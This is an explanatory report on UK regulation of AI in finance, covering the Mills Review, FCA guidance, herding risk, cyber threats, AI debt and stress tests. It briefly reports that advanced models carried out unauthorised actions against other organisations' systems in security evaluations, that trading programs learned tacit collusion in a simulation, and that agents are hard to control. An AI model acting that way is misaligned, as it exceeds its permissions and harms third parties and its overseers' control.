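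On 8 June, while the survey was still open, Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wrote that "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI". The trade publication FOW (2026) reports that the FCA was asking firms how they oversee AI systems, monitor results, explain decisions and treat vulnerable customers fairly. The FCA had used a similar format in May, when it published examples from a review of sanctions controls at more than 150 firms.

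### The Mills Review

Meanwhile, the FCA launched the Mills Review, a longer study of AI in financial services sold to ordinary consumers. The launch came on 27 January, a week after the committee's report, so the FCA had almost certainly planned the review beforehand. The FCA's board commissioned Sheldon Mills, who led the review, to look ahead to 2030 and beyond. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* gives late February as the deadline for feedback, which left outside groups about a month to respond.

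The FCA published the Mills Review's 147-page report on 6 July. Mills made seven non-binding recommendations to the FCA's board. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) sets them out in detail.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter | Review general-purpose AI outside the perimeter within three to six months, and consider asking the government for stronger powers |
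| Strengthen system-wide coordination | Coordinate work on resilience, data, competition, security and consumer protection |
| Monitor the move to autonomous models | Clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply, and improve the management of model risk |
| Scale up the FCA's AI Lab | Build the FCA's own ability to evaluate AI models and systems |
| Enable "agentic finance" | Set out how firms can authorise and identify AI agents, and who answers for them |
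| Use AI agents in supervision | Have the FCA use agents to oversee firms and spot wider risks |
| Develop a public-interest AI service | Give consumers free access to reliable financial information and guidance |

Mills's third recommendation is close to the committee's. He wanted the FCA to explain how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and how firms can prove that customers got good outcomes. Firms had told him that clearer guidance would make them more confident about new uses of AI. This is good evidence that the committee had identified a real problem, because an FCA executive with no obvious reason to criticise his employer reached much the same conclusion six months later.

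The fourth would change how the FCA supervises. In 2025 its supervisors did not inspect individual models. Mills wanted the FCA to be able to study how models behave in practice, instead of having to rely on what firms and their suppliers said about them.

A&O Shearman was least convinced by the seventh, because a free service would probably need public money. Many of the people who most need free guidance also might not use it if it came from an AI system. In research that the FCA commissioned for the review, 45% of consumers saw no benefit from AI in financial services, and they tended to be older and on lower incomes.

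### Why the two regimes stay as they are

Mills left the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged. He called the UK's framework a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system", according to the law firm HSF Kramer. This was not very surprising, because Smith had ruled out new AI regulations a month earlier.

No firm that spoke to the review argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime holds people accountable. This is some evidence in the regime's favour, since executives would benefit personally from a weaker one. But executives who wanted less personal liability might hesitate to ask the regulator for it.

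Mills also argued for keeping the regime on the grounds that a firm racing to adopt AI might treat penalties as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". Suppose a lender expects a new AI product to earn £50 million and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a £20 million fine. The expected fine is £5 million, so the lender goes ahead. The manager in charge may be less willing if the same failure could end her career, because her share of the £50 million is unlikely to make up for that.

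This only works if the regulator can find the responsible manager. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains how Mills divided AI use into five stages, according to what the human does:

- An operator uses AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- A consultant gives guidance while the AI compares options and recommends one.
- An approver authorises what the AI has prepared.
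- An observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

Mills thought the Senior Managers Regime would work well for the first three. For approvers and observers, he thought the regulator might struggle to identify who is responsible for what an AI system does. The regime's deterrent effect may therefore be weakest for the most autonomous systems.

The approver stage can look safer than it is. If an employee authorises 300 AI-prepared loan decisions in a 7.5-hour day, she has 90 seconds for each. She might catch an obvious mistake but would struggle to notice that the system had misread someone's income. TLT advises firms that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. A firm should be able to state what that person is supposed to do, what information she gets and when she can intervene.

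In the October 2026 survey, agents that needed human approval for certain actions were much more common than agents with broad autonomy. Leaving the rules unchanged therefore looks reasonable for most current uses, though a fair number of firms had already reached the approver stage. Mills expected pressure on the rules to grow and wanted the FCA to keep assessing whether they needed to change.

### AI that acts for the customer

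Most AI tools for consumers still explain and compare options. The FCA's research found that 16% of people used AI to help with their personal finances, and about one in five were open to letting AI make decisions for them.

Mills thought agents could help with old problems, such as the roughly £300 billion that UK savers keep in accounts paying little interest. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain about £3 billion a year without having to remember to switch.

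Mills listed data, identity, authorisation and payment among the building blocks that agentic finance needs. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to keep her £20,000 of savings in whichever easy-access account pays most. The agent needs accurate data about the accounts. Her bank has to confirm who she is, that the agent acts for her, and that she has allowed it to move this much money. The payment then has to go through without her approving it, but existing payment systems assume that a person approves each one.

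The other two are liability and an audit trail, which matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent puts her deposit in an account with 90 days' notice, mistaking it for an easy-access one, and she loses a flat because she cannot withdraw the money in time. Her bank followed a valid instruction. The agent's developer blames a comparison site that labelled the account wrongly. She authorised the agent, but not to lock up her money. A record of the agent's actions would show where the error started, though it would not settle who should pay.

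Mills warned that if firms could not tell who was liable for an AI agent's mistakes, they would probably protect themselves by making customers confirm every transfer. Customers would then lose much of the benefit of having an agent. He recommended a targeted framework built on existing regulation instead of a new regime.

In an April speech, the FCA's chief data officer said that agentic commerce demanded "a fundamentally new approach" (Rusu 2026, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Firms must communicate transparently with customers (O’Hanlon 2026, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*, Insurance Post).

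The FCA addressed technology companies as well as the firms it authorises. It has much less power over technology companies, so a developer with no authorisation to lose has less reason to meet its expectations. The developer of the savings agent could be in that position.

### The perimeter review

Mills gave only the perimeter review a short deadline, of three to six months. The review would look at how people use general-purpose AI models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and whether the companies behind those models have an unfair advantage over regulated firms. This matters because people who act on a chatbot's suggestions do so without the protections of regulated advice.

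Some accounts treated the recommended review as a commitment. A&O Shearman's opening summary says that the FCA "will" review the perimeter, but the firm's more detailed account makes clear that Mills only recommended it. *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in September the FCA was still considering whether to hold a review. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that peers had challenged the FCA that month over whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT.

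Counted from 6 July, the recommended period runs from 6 October 2026 to 6 January 2027. As of early December, the FCA does not appear to have announced the start of a review or any findings. It could still begin one before 6 January, but a review of how people use chatbots across five kinds of product would be hard to finish by then.

Mills also suggested that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen its powers under the designated activities regime. This regime lets the Treasury choose an activity and have the FCA make rules for anyone who carries it on, without requiring them to become authorised. In principle, the FCA could then require a chatbot to state that its suggestions are not regulated advice, or to check which country the user is in before answering. An AI company might accept duties like these more readily than full authorisation, which would reduce the risk of its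 chatbot refusing to discuss money at all.

### The October examples

The FCA's new document, *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, is a web page that the FCA revised on 1 December. The examples come from the FCA's discussions with the industry, supervision of firms and testing programmes. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep important services running when something fails.

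The FCA classes the page as "good and poor practice". The examples illustrate rules but are not binding themselves, so a firm may meet a rule in some other way. An example could still matter in an enforcement case, because a firm that did what the FCA had publicly described as poor practice would find it hard to argue that it could not have known better. The FCA was more tentative in its 2 September observations on cyber resilience and frontier AI (the most capable models), which introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

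The FCA identified "overreliance" on AI providers as one poor practice, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. Suppose an insurer buys a tool that flags suspicious claims. The supplier updates the tool, and the share of honest claims it flags rises from 1% to 3%. On 50,000 honest claims a year, that means 1,000 more customers facing an investigation. An insurer that trusts its supplier might learn of this from complaints months later, whereas one that reruns the tool on a few thousand of its own old claims after every update would probably find out the same day.

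The FCA also takes unrepresentative data seriously. *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), which the law firm WilmerHale wrote six months before the examples came out, says the FCA treats data quality as a matter of how a firm conducts its business, not a technical detail. It says firms risk enforcement if they use poor, outdated or unrepresentative data, or if their decision-makers do not understand the data's limits. The hypothetical lender that piloted its system only on people with monthly salaries, and later refused a care worker paid weekly, would have relied on unrepresentative data.

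WilmerHale also lists firms that do not treat AI decisions as business decisions subject to proper governance. In the FCA's view, using AI does not reduce a senior manager's accountability, even if the firm has outsourced the system. For example, a lending manager would need to know how many more people a stricter refusal threshold would turn away and be able to justify that threshold. The manager could not leave the choice to the data team as a technical setting.

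The FCA published the examples on the same day as Rusu (2026), *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech Jessica Rusu gave at a Bloomberg event to accompany them. According to Latham & Watkins, the speech confirmed that the FCA was working the Mills recommendations into its current projects and was becoming an "agentic regulator" itself. Its own use of agents fits the sixth recommendation. Agents would be useful to a regulator with so many firms to watch, but the FCA will have to manage the same risks of error and opacity that it warns firms about.

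### Is it what the committee asked for?

The FCA met the committee's deadline. Its page covers both subjects on which the MPs wanted "comprehensive, practical guidance", as well as operational resilience, which the committee had not included in this recommendation.

On consumer protection, the FCA sensibly focused on vulnerable customers, whom the committee was worried about. Its page deals with them under the Consumer Duty, but it cannot be comprehensive because some of firms' questions concern data protection law, and the ICO had still not published its code on automated decisions by early December. For example, a lender needs answers from both regulators to know what explanation it owes a refused applicant.

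The guidance for senior managers looks weaker. The committee wanted to know what level of assurance the FCA expects from them, meaning how sure a manager must be that a system works properly, and on what evidence. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in November that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The article's headline refers to an "accountability gap" for senior managers.

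Latham & Watkins found the page more useful. It advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices, and drew up action points for doing so. Both firms may be right. A manager can use examples to improve her controls and still not know when they are good enough. If one firm checks its results every month for each type of customer and another never checks, the first is clearly following the better practice. But a manager who checks twice a year still does not know whether the FCA would consider that reasonable.

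The committee did not ask for a precise threshold, and a single number would make little sense for both a chatbot and a credit model. But the FCA could give worked examples of borderline cases. A good first example would be Addleshaw Goddard's hypothetical AI tool, which helps most customers but seriously harms 5% of them. If Rundle is right, a manager responsible for such a tool knows little more about her personal liability than she did in January.

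On the available evidence, the FCA has carried out much of the first recommendation. Its response was practical and on time but less comprehensive than the committee wanted, and the largest gap seems to be in its coverage of senior managers.

### Testing AI with the FCA

The FCA's two testing programmes, both part of its AI Lab, provide examples and also give some firms much more direct help than a web page can. The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA runs in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, is for firms that are still experimenting with AI. Any such financial services firm can apply for access to datasets, software and powerful computers.

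AI Live Testing lets firms that are ready to use a system in real conditions do so under closer supervision than usual, with technical help from a company called Advai. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reports that many of the first applications were for retail services. Firms were testing AI to give financial advice, handle complaints, and help people deal with debt and make better spending decisions.

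These are useful to test because the problems may appear only with real customers. A debt assistant could answer a developer's questions correctly and still confuse someone who has missed three payments but mentions only two. The FCA can see the mistake while it affects few people, and the firm can fix it before offering the assistant to everyone.

The programme is small. In a feedback statement, the FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each, and said it might accept more. It expected the first cohort to start in October 2025, and applications for the second opened in January 2026. Even 20 firms would be 0.04% of those the FCA regulates. Participants also volunteered to let the regulator watch them closely, so they are probably more careful than most firms. The FCA can learn from them what good practice looks like, but it cannot use them to estimate how common good practice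 is.

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal for live testing, and they were strongly supportive, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Respondents, writing before any testing had begun, thought it could help firms put principles into practice and reduce the uncertainty that often stalls AI projects.

The FCA promised an evaluation report at the end of a process of about 12 months. So far, the main lessons it has made public seem to be those in the October examples. To judge whether the programme protects customers, the evaluation would need to cover how many errors the tests found, whether firms fixed them, and whether the tests led any firm to abandon a system, because a count of successful launches would measure innovation much more than safety.

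In November the FCA added another source of examples, an online collection of real cases of AI adoption meant to help firms spot trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). This may help a small firm that wants to know what its competitors are doing. It does less to address the committee's concerns, because a case can succeed commercially without anyone having checked how vulnerable customers were treated.

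### Will the examples harden into rules?

Before the FCA published any more guidance, some in the industry were wary of it. TheCityUK, which represents financial and related professional services, told the Mills Review that its members wanted targeted clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to particular uses of AI, but disagreed about how to get it. Some saw value in non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem, and feared that it would become rules in practice. Linklaters had raised the same objection to the committee's recommendation.

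Later events partly support them. Within two weeks, Latham & Watkins told firms to prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations and to expect more scrutiny of their AI. Lawyers also expected the FCA to crack down on failings it had found at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. A cautious compliance department that reads this advice may well treat every example as compulsory.

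It is too early to say whether the FCA will do the same. Law firms also gain business from predictions of a crackdown, and as of October 2025 David Geale of the FCA knew of no intervention over a firm's management of AI. The risk is greatest for small firms. A large bank can explain to its supervisor why it departs from an example, while a broker with ten staff will probably copy it, even if it was written for a bank.

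Customers might benefit if firms treat some of the FCA's examples as rules. For instance, a firm that feels obliged to check its results for vulnerable customers helps them even if the check isn't legally required. Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* quotes Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, who thought the examples were especially important where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. He also wanted firms to match their controls to each use of AI, which is hard to do by copying a list.

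Most of the published reaction to the examples of good practice comes from law firms and consultants, who work for the industry. The best evidence of what consumers want is the FCA's research for the Mills Review. It found that 67% worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong, and 68% about misuse of their data. When asked what would matter most in deciding whether to use AI for their finances, 32% chose protection if something goes wrong and 30% chose evidence that the AI is accurate and reliable. The examples might help with accuracy, but they give customers no new right to compensation.

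## How could AI destabilise the financial system?

The FCA's examples may help a firm control its own AI, but a financial crisis can start even when every firm's system is working as its owner intended. If ten fund managers each sell a falling bond, each may be acting sensibly, but together they can crash its price. Herding occurs when many market participants buy or sell the same things at the same time, which enlarges price moves. The committee worried that AI trading could make it worse. AI also gives attackers better tools for breaking into banks and their suppliers. AI companies have borrowed so much that a loss of confidence in them could hurt even lenders that don't use AI.

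### How selling feeds on itself

In an invented example, ten funds each hold £10bn of the same bond. Some of them use an AI model that sells a tenth of a fund's holding whenever the price has fallen 2% since its last sale. Every £1bn of sales lowers the price by 0.2%. Then bad news lowers the price by 2%.

If three funds use the model, each sells £1bn and the price falls by a further 0.6%, which is too little to trigger more selling. If all ten use it, they sell £10bn in total and the price falls by another 2%, which triggers a second round. Each fund then sells £0.9bn of its remaining £9bn, and the price falls by a further 1.8%.

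| Funds using the model | Sales in round one | Price fall | Sales in round two | Price fall | Total further fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £3bn | 0.6% | none | none | 0.6% |
| 9 | £9bn | 1.8% | none | none | 1.8% |
| 10 | £10bn | 2.0% | £9bn | 1.8% | about 3.8% |

Adding the tenth fund more than doubles the damage, so a regulator who had seen nine funds get through a bad day would have had little warning of how much harm ten could cause.

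The outcome also depends on who is buying. If a pension fund had bought £1bn of the bonds in round one, the price would have fallen by 1.8% and there would have been no round two. It also helps if funds sell at different points. If one fund sold after a 2% fall, another after 3%, another after 4% and so on, only one would sell, and the price would slip by 0.2%, too little to make the others sell.

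All of this can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes a simple rule that has the same effect in share markets. Leveraged exchange-traded funds borrow to multiply the daily return on shares. A fund that promises double the return might hold $200m of shares, bought with $100m of investors' money and $100m of borrowed money. If the shares fall 10%, the fund has $180m of shares and only $80m of investors' money, so it must sell $20m of shares to get back to holding twice its investors' money. Those sales lower the price further.

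AI could make herding worse by making firms more alike. If many firms use the same few models, trained on similar data, their systems may interpret news in the same way. 凤凰网 notes that a faulty update from one supplier could also make several firms' trading systems miscalculate risk at the same time.

AI could also leave less time to react. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FPC warned that AI agents could make deposits, as well as investments, move faster. For example, a small bank might have £10bn of easy-access savings and £1.5bn of cash when a rival offers a better rate and draws away £2bn. If customers move the money themselves over two months, the bank can raise its own rate or borrow. If their agents move it in one afternoon, the bank is £500m short by the evening, even though nobody doubted that it was sound. It could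 probably borrow the difference from the central bank, but other customers might hear of this and leave too.

The October 2026 survey found that few firms plan to let agents execute trades, and in July the Bank said that trading firms were using more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. But having a person approve each trade does not necessarily prevent herding. If ten managers ask the same model what to do about a falling bond and all follow its advice to sell, they still sell together, though slightly later than automated systems would.

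### Do AI traders herd?

The best-known simulation is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. They built an artificial market in which several programs had some information about an asset's true value and traded it repeatedly, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Each program tried orders of different sizes, recorded the profits, and gradually shifted towards the orders that had earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

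Competing traders with the same information should trade on it heavily until most of the profit has gone. These programs learned to hold back, which kept their profits above the competitive level. When there was little random trading, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded too heavily. It then traded heavily itself, which made the rival's behaviour unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect this behaviour, but they still held back because they all made the same mistake in learning. After losing money on a large order through bad luck, a program tended to avoid large orders.

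This is evidence of collusion, which is a different problem from herding. The programs traded too cautiously, whereas a crash happens when investors sell too readily. Collusion costs other investors money and makes prices less informative, but it does not by itself cause a panic. It matters more for stability that programs with the same design went wrong in the same way without communicating.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), tested whether language models herd in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They used a classic experiment that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. Participants trade an asset one after another. Each sees the price and the earlier trades, and gets a private clue, which may be wrong, about the asset's value. A participant is herding if, for example, her clue points to selling but she buys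 because everyone else is buying.

The models relied mostly on their private clues and herded less than the professionals had. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI trading advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But by explicitly telling the models to maximise profit, the economists could get them to herd in situations where doing so was profitable. The models also showed some human biases.

Hansen and Lee's experiment measures imitation, but the ten funds in the bond example sell together without imitating anyone, because they follow the same rule. Each participant in the experiment had a private clue, whereas trading models at rival firms may all receive the same news. If those firms use copies of one model, the copies can all sell at the same moment. The study is good evidence that AI might reduce one cause of herding, but it provides little evidence about what happens when many firms share a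 model.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* by Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) addresses that question more directly. Lopez-Lira had language models trade in a simulated stock market, some as value investors, who look for cheap shares, and others as momentum traders, who buy shares that have been rising. The models kept to their roles, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could produce correlated trading. It seems to follow that funds could share a model fairly safely if their instructions differed enough, and that funds using different models might still herd if they gave them the same instructions.

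The Bank is also studying the problem through Project Logos, a collaboration with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks). The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden told the committee that this kind of work could examine when agents herd and how to prevent it, for example by giving them goals that take account of the public interest.

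Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how likely it is in the real market. That depends on how many funds use similar models, what those funds hold, and how much they have borrowed, all of which researchers have to assume. Simulations also usually leave out risk managers and kill switches, which could stop a runaway model but could also make a market fall worse. For example, if ten funds all switch off their models after a 5% fall, the market loses ten potential buyers at once.

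Language models' training data may also include accounts of the classic experiments, in which case the models could behave better in the laboratory than in a crisis nobody has written about yet. There is no good estimate yet of whether AI would increase or reduce herding overall. In July the Bank asked whether regulators could detect such collective behaviour as it builds up and step in to contain it.

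### Cyber-attacks and the rush to patch

Concern about AI and cyber-attacks rose sharply in spring 2026, when new frontier models were much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated attacks on small company networks. The newest models completed both of its harder tests, which no earlier model had done. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to work out how a piece of software functions, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

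Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests do not prove that a model could break into a well-protected bank. But the institute gave reasons why the tests might understate what the models could do, and models have improved since. In May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks*).

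Defenders have the same tools. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate, and attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update. However, every flaw somebody finds makes work for the firms that use the software, and an attacker needs only one that a firm has missed. For each flaw, a bank has to check whether it is real, find out which of its systems contain it, test the fix, and install it without breaking anything.

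Security patches can themselves cause outages. If a bank installs 100 patches a month and one in 500 causes an outage, it will have an outage about every five months. With 1,000 patches a month, it will have about two outages a month, even if no attacker gets in. Hurried testing would probably raise the failure rate as well.

There is little time to prepare for dangerous AI capabilities because they spread. Developers keep their best models closed, running them on their own computers and trying to block harmful requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and its safeguards are often easy to remove. In July the Bank of England cited evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. By November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank were warning that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it,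 as Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports.

An attack on one company becomes a financial crisis when it stops payments for long enough or destroys confidence. If attackers got into a software company that serves six banks, and the company shut down its service to contain the damage, the banks could not send payments, even if the attackers had stolen nothing. Businesses waiting for the money could not pay wages or suppliers. Other banks would not know whether the six were safe, so they would stop lending to them, and worried customers would try to withdraw their savings. Even after the software was running again, the six banks would have to make sure their records were correct before they reopened.

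The FPC considered three scenarios in July. In the best one, defenders stay ahead, but constant patching still strains firms and causes some outages. In another, the large banks protect themselves well, but disruption comes through smaller shared suppliers, or through energy and telecoms. In the worst, capable models reach criminals quickly while firms adapt slowly. Unfixed flaws pile up, and attackers use the same weakness against several firms at once. All three scenarios require much faster patching, so some extra operational risk is close to certain.

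Firms are worried too. In the October survey, 57% of respondents judged the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale to be high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years, according to DIGIT. In a Bank survey from the first half of the year, which finished before the latest models came out, 82% of respondents already put cyber-attacks among the top five risks to the UK financial system.

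In an August letter, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks for the G20, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, is also the Bank's Governor, so the letter is not fully independent support for the Bank's view. Martin also reports more direct evidence that advanced models carried out unauthorised activities against other organisations' systems during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute.

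### A fall in AI share prices

A financial firm that avoids AI completely could still lose money if AI companies' shares collapsed. The committee's report did not name this danger, although the FPC had warned of it in October 2025, three months before the report came out, and published an analysis of it in December.

One danger is a fall in the share prices of AI companies, which made up roughly a quarter of the world's stock market by value in July 2026. They accounted for about half of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, which itself accounted for about half the value of the world's shares. If AI companies' shares fell by 40%, global share prices would drop by about 10% even if all other shares held their value.

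Bank staff modelled a hypothetical crash in which US shares fall by 45% over six quarters. The extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, so a company that refinances £100m of debt pays an extra £3.5m a year. The scenario takes 2.2 percentage points off UK GDP. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of that, and falling share prices for just over a third.

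UK banks had shown in earlier exercises that they could withstand shocks at least this bad, and the Bank thought a fall in shares alone was unlikely to threaten the UK's financial stability directly. But government bond markets kept working normally in the scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not.

Debt is the main reason the risk is growing. When a borrower cannot repay, the lender takes the loss and may then lend less to everyone else, whereas a shareholder's loss usually affects only the shareholder. AI companies can no longer pay for most of their data centres out of their own profits. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. It estimates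 their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, which do not appear as ordinary debt in their accounts, at more than $4 trillion.

Some of this debt may outlast the things it pays for. Most of it has financed data centre buildings and is due to be repaid over more than ten years. If a company borrows for 15 years and its building can no longer house the latest chips after seven, it has eight years of payments left on a property that may earn very little.

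Some of the demand for AI may also be weaker than it looks. Suppose a chip maker invests $10bn in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10bn in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors lose confidence in the AI company, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that circular financing of this kind makes real demand hard to gauge.

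Borrowing by investors can then spread the losses to other markets. Hedge funds are lightly regulated and often borrow to enlarge their bets. A fund with £10bn of its own money and £40bn of loans would lose £2.5bn, a quarter of its own money, if its £50bn of assets fell by 5%. To go back to holding assets worth five times its own money, it would have to sell £10bn of them, leaving £37.5bn. It may well sell government bonds, because they are the easiest to sell, so a fall in chip makers' shares can push up the interest rate the British government pays. In July, hedge funds' balances with the banks that finance their share trading were about 40% higher than a year earlier.

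There are good reasons not to expect a disaster. AI companies' profits have grown quickly, and most of the largest borrowers have high credit ratings and little debt for their size. In November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week, then recovered some of it. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the damage to other markets was limited. This partial test is better evidence than any hypothetical scenario, although it involved one sharp week and not a lasting change in investors' views of AI.

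The share prices could be wrong even if AI succeeds. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) quotes Bailey as saying "Everybody's priced to be a winner," but competing companies cannot all win. AI's success also harms some other businesses. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in software companies because they feared that AI would replace those companies' products. This worried private credit funds, which lend directly to companies without going through banks or bond markets, because they had lent a lot to software businesses.

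### How the FPC's assessment changed

In April 2025, the FPC set out a framework with four things to watch: AI in the main decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber-attacks. Its assessments of some risks have since changed much faster than others, according to Breeden's letter, the July report and the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

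| Date | AI use by financial firms | Cyber risk | AI share prices and debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Two of the four things to watch | One of the four | Not among the four |
| October to December 2025 | No systemic risk yet | Still being watched | Flagged, then analysed |
| April 2026 | Not yet systemic, but likely to grow, perhaps rapidly | Still one of the four | Disruption to software companies added |
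| July 2026 | Mostly lower-risk tasks in trading | A "significant increase" in risk | Debt growing fast from a modest base |
| November 2026 | Still limited in the most important functions | "A more prominent threat" | More likely to spread stress between markets |

The FPC's view of how financial firms use AI has changed little since it first looked for systemic risk. It expected that risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and in April 2026 asked the Bank and the FCA to look more closely at AI agents in payments and trading. In November it still thought firms were making only limited use of agents in the functions most important to the financial system. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, and cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups.

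The committee's view of cyber risk changed much faster. In April its members were discussing what might happen if firms adopted more AI. By July they were dealing with attackers who could use the new models against any bank, including one that had not adopted AI itself.

By November the FPC was most concerned about several things going wrong at once. An outage at a payments supplier, which would be a minor problem on a quiet day, could stop hedge funds from paying their lenders on time if it happened while technology shares were collapsing. The lenders might then seize the funds' bonds and sell them into a falling market.

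## What is an AI stress test, and is the Bank of England running one?

A stress test estimates in advance how much damage a day like that could do. The committee found that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran AI-specific stress tests for cyber-attacks or market shocks. By early December 2026, the Bank had announced an AI cyber scenario for 2027. It had not decided whether to test how AI could affect financial markets, which was the stated purpose of the committee's recommendation.

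### The tests the Bank already runs

"AI stress test" could mean adding AI to any of four existing exercises, which measure quite different things.

| Exercise | Who takes part | What it measures | Can a firm fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital stress test | The largest UK banks | Whether each bank could absorb heavy losses | Yes |
| System-wide exploratory scenario | Banks, insurers, funds and other investors | How firms' reactions to a shock combine | No |
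| CBEST | One firm at a time | Whether hired attackers can get into its systems, and how it responds | No, but it has to fix the weaknesses |
| Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | Firms that provide important services, such as payments | How firms and the sector cope with disruption and restore services | No, but supervisors can follow up weaknesses |

The capital test is the best known. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, and most of it comes from shareholders and past profits. Suppose a bank has £28bn of capital against £200bn of risk-adjusted loans, a ratio of 14%, and the pass mark is 7.5%. If it lost £10bn in the Bank of England's imaginary recession, its ratio would fall to about 9% and it would pass. A £14bn loss would reduce the ratio to 7%, and the regulators would expect the bank to strengthen its finances.

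The Bank of England publishes each bank's results. The banks in the 2025 test included HSBC, Barclays and Santander, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, said the seven largest "sailed through" in Newsio's *Bank of England warns of heightened risks but trims banks reserve requirements* (2025). The Bank concluded that banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions were much worse than expected.

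The Bank could easily add AI to this test by assuming that some AI companies default on their loans. But the test would not detect herding, because the Bank decides in advance how far prices fall. If a bank planned to sell £5bn of bonds in the scenario, the sale would not lower their price.

The system-wide exploratory scenario deals with this problem. Firms describe how they would react to a shock, and the Bank works out how their combined reactions would affect prices and lending. For example, a hedge fund might plan to survive by borrowing more from its bank, while the bank plans to stop lending to hedge funds. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but comparing them shows that they conflict. The exercise has no pass mark because it is meant to find weaknesses in the system. Claims Journal notes that the current exercise is the second the UK has run.

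CBEST is a simulated attack on one firm. Security specialists study how real criminals or hostile states would attack it, then try those methods on its live systems, usually while only a few of its staff know about the test. They might get in with a careless employee's password and see how close they can get to the payment system before anyone notices.

The Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test can start from the assumption that attackers have already succeeded. It then tests whether firms can recover within their "impact tolerances", as Tom Mutton of the Bank called them when speaking to the Treasury Committee. An impact tolerance is the most disruption a firm can allow to an important service. A bank that must restore payments by the end of the day but needs 30 hours to rebuild its records would miss its limit, even if its defences were excellent. A test across several firms can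 also find problems that none of them would find alone. For example, six banks might all plan to call the same emergency contractor, which only has enough staff to help two.

### What the committee wanted, and Hall's lesson from 2008

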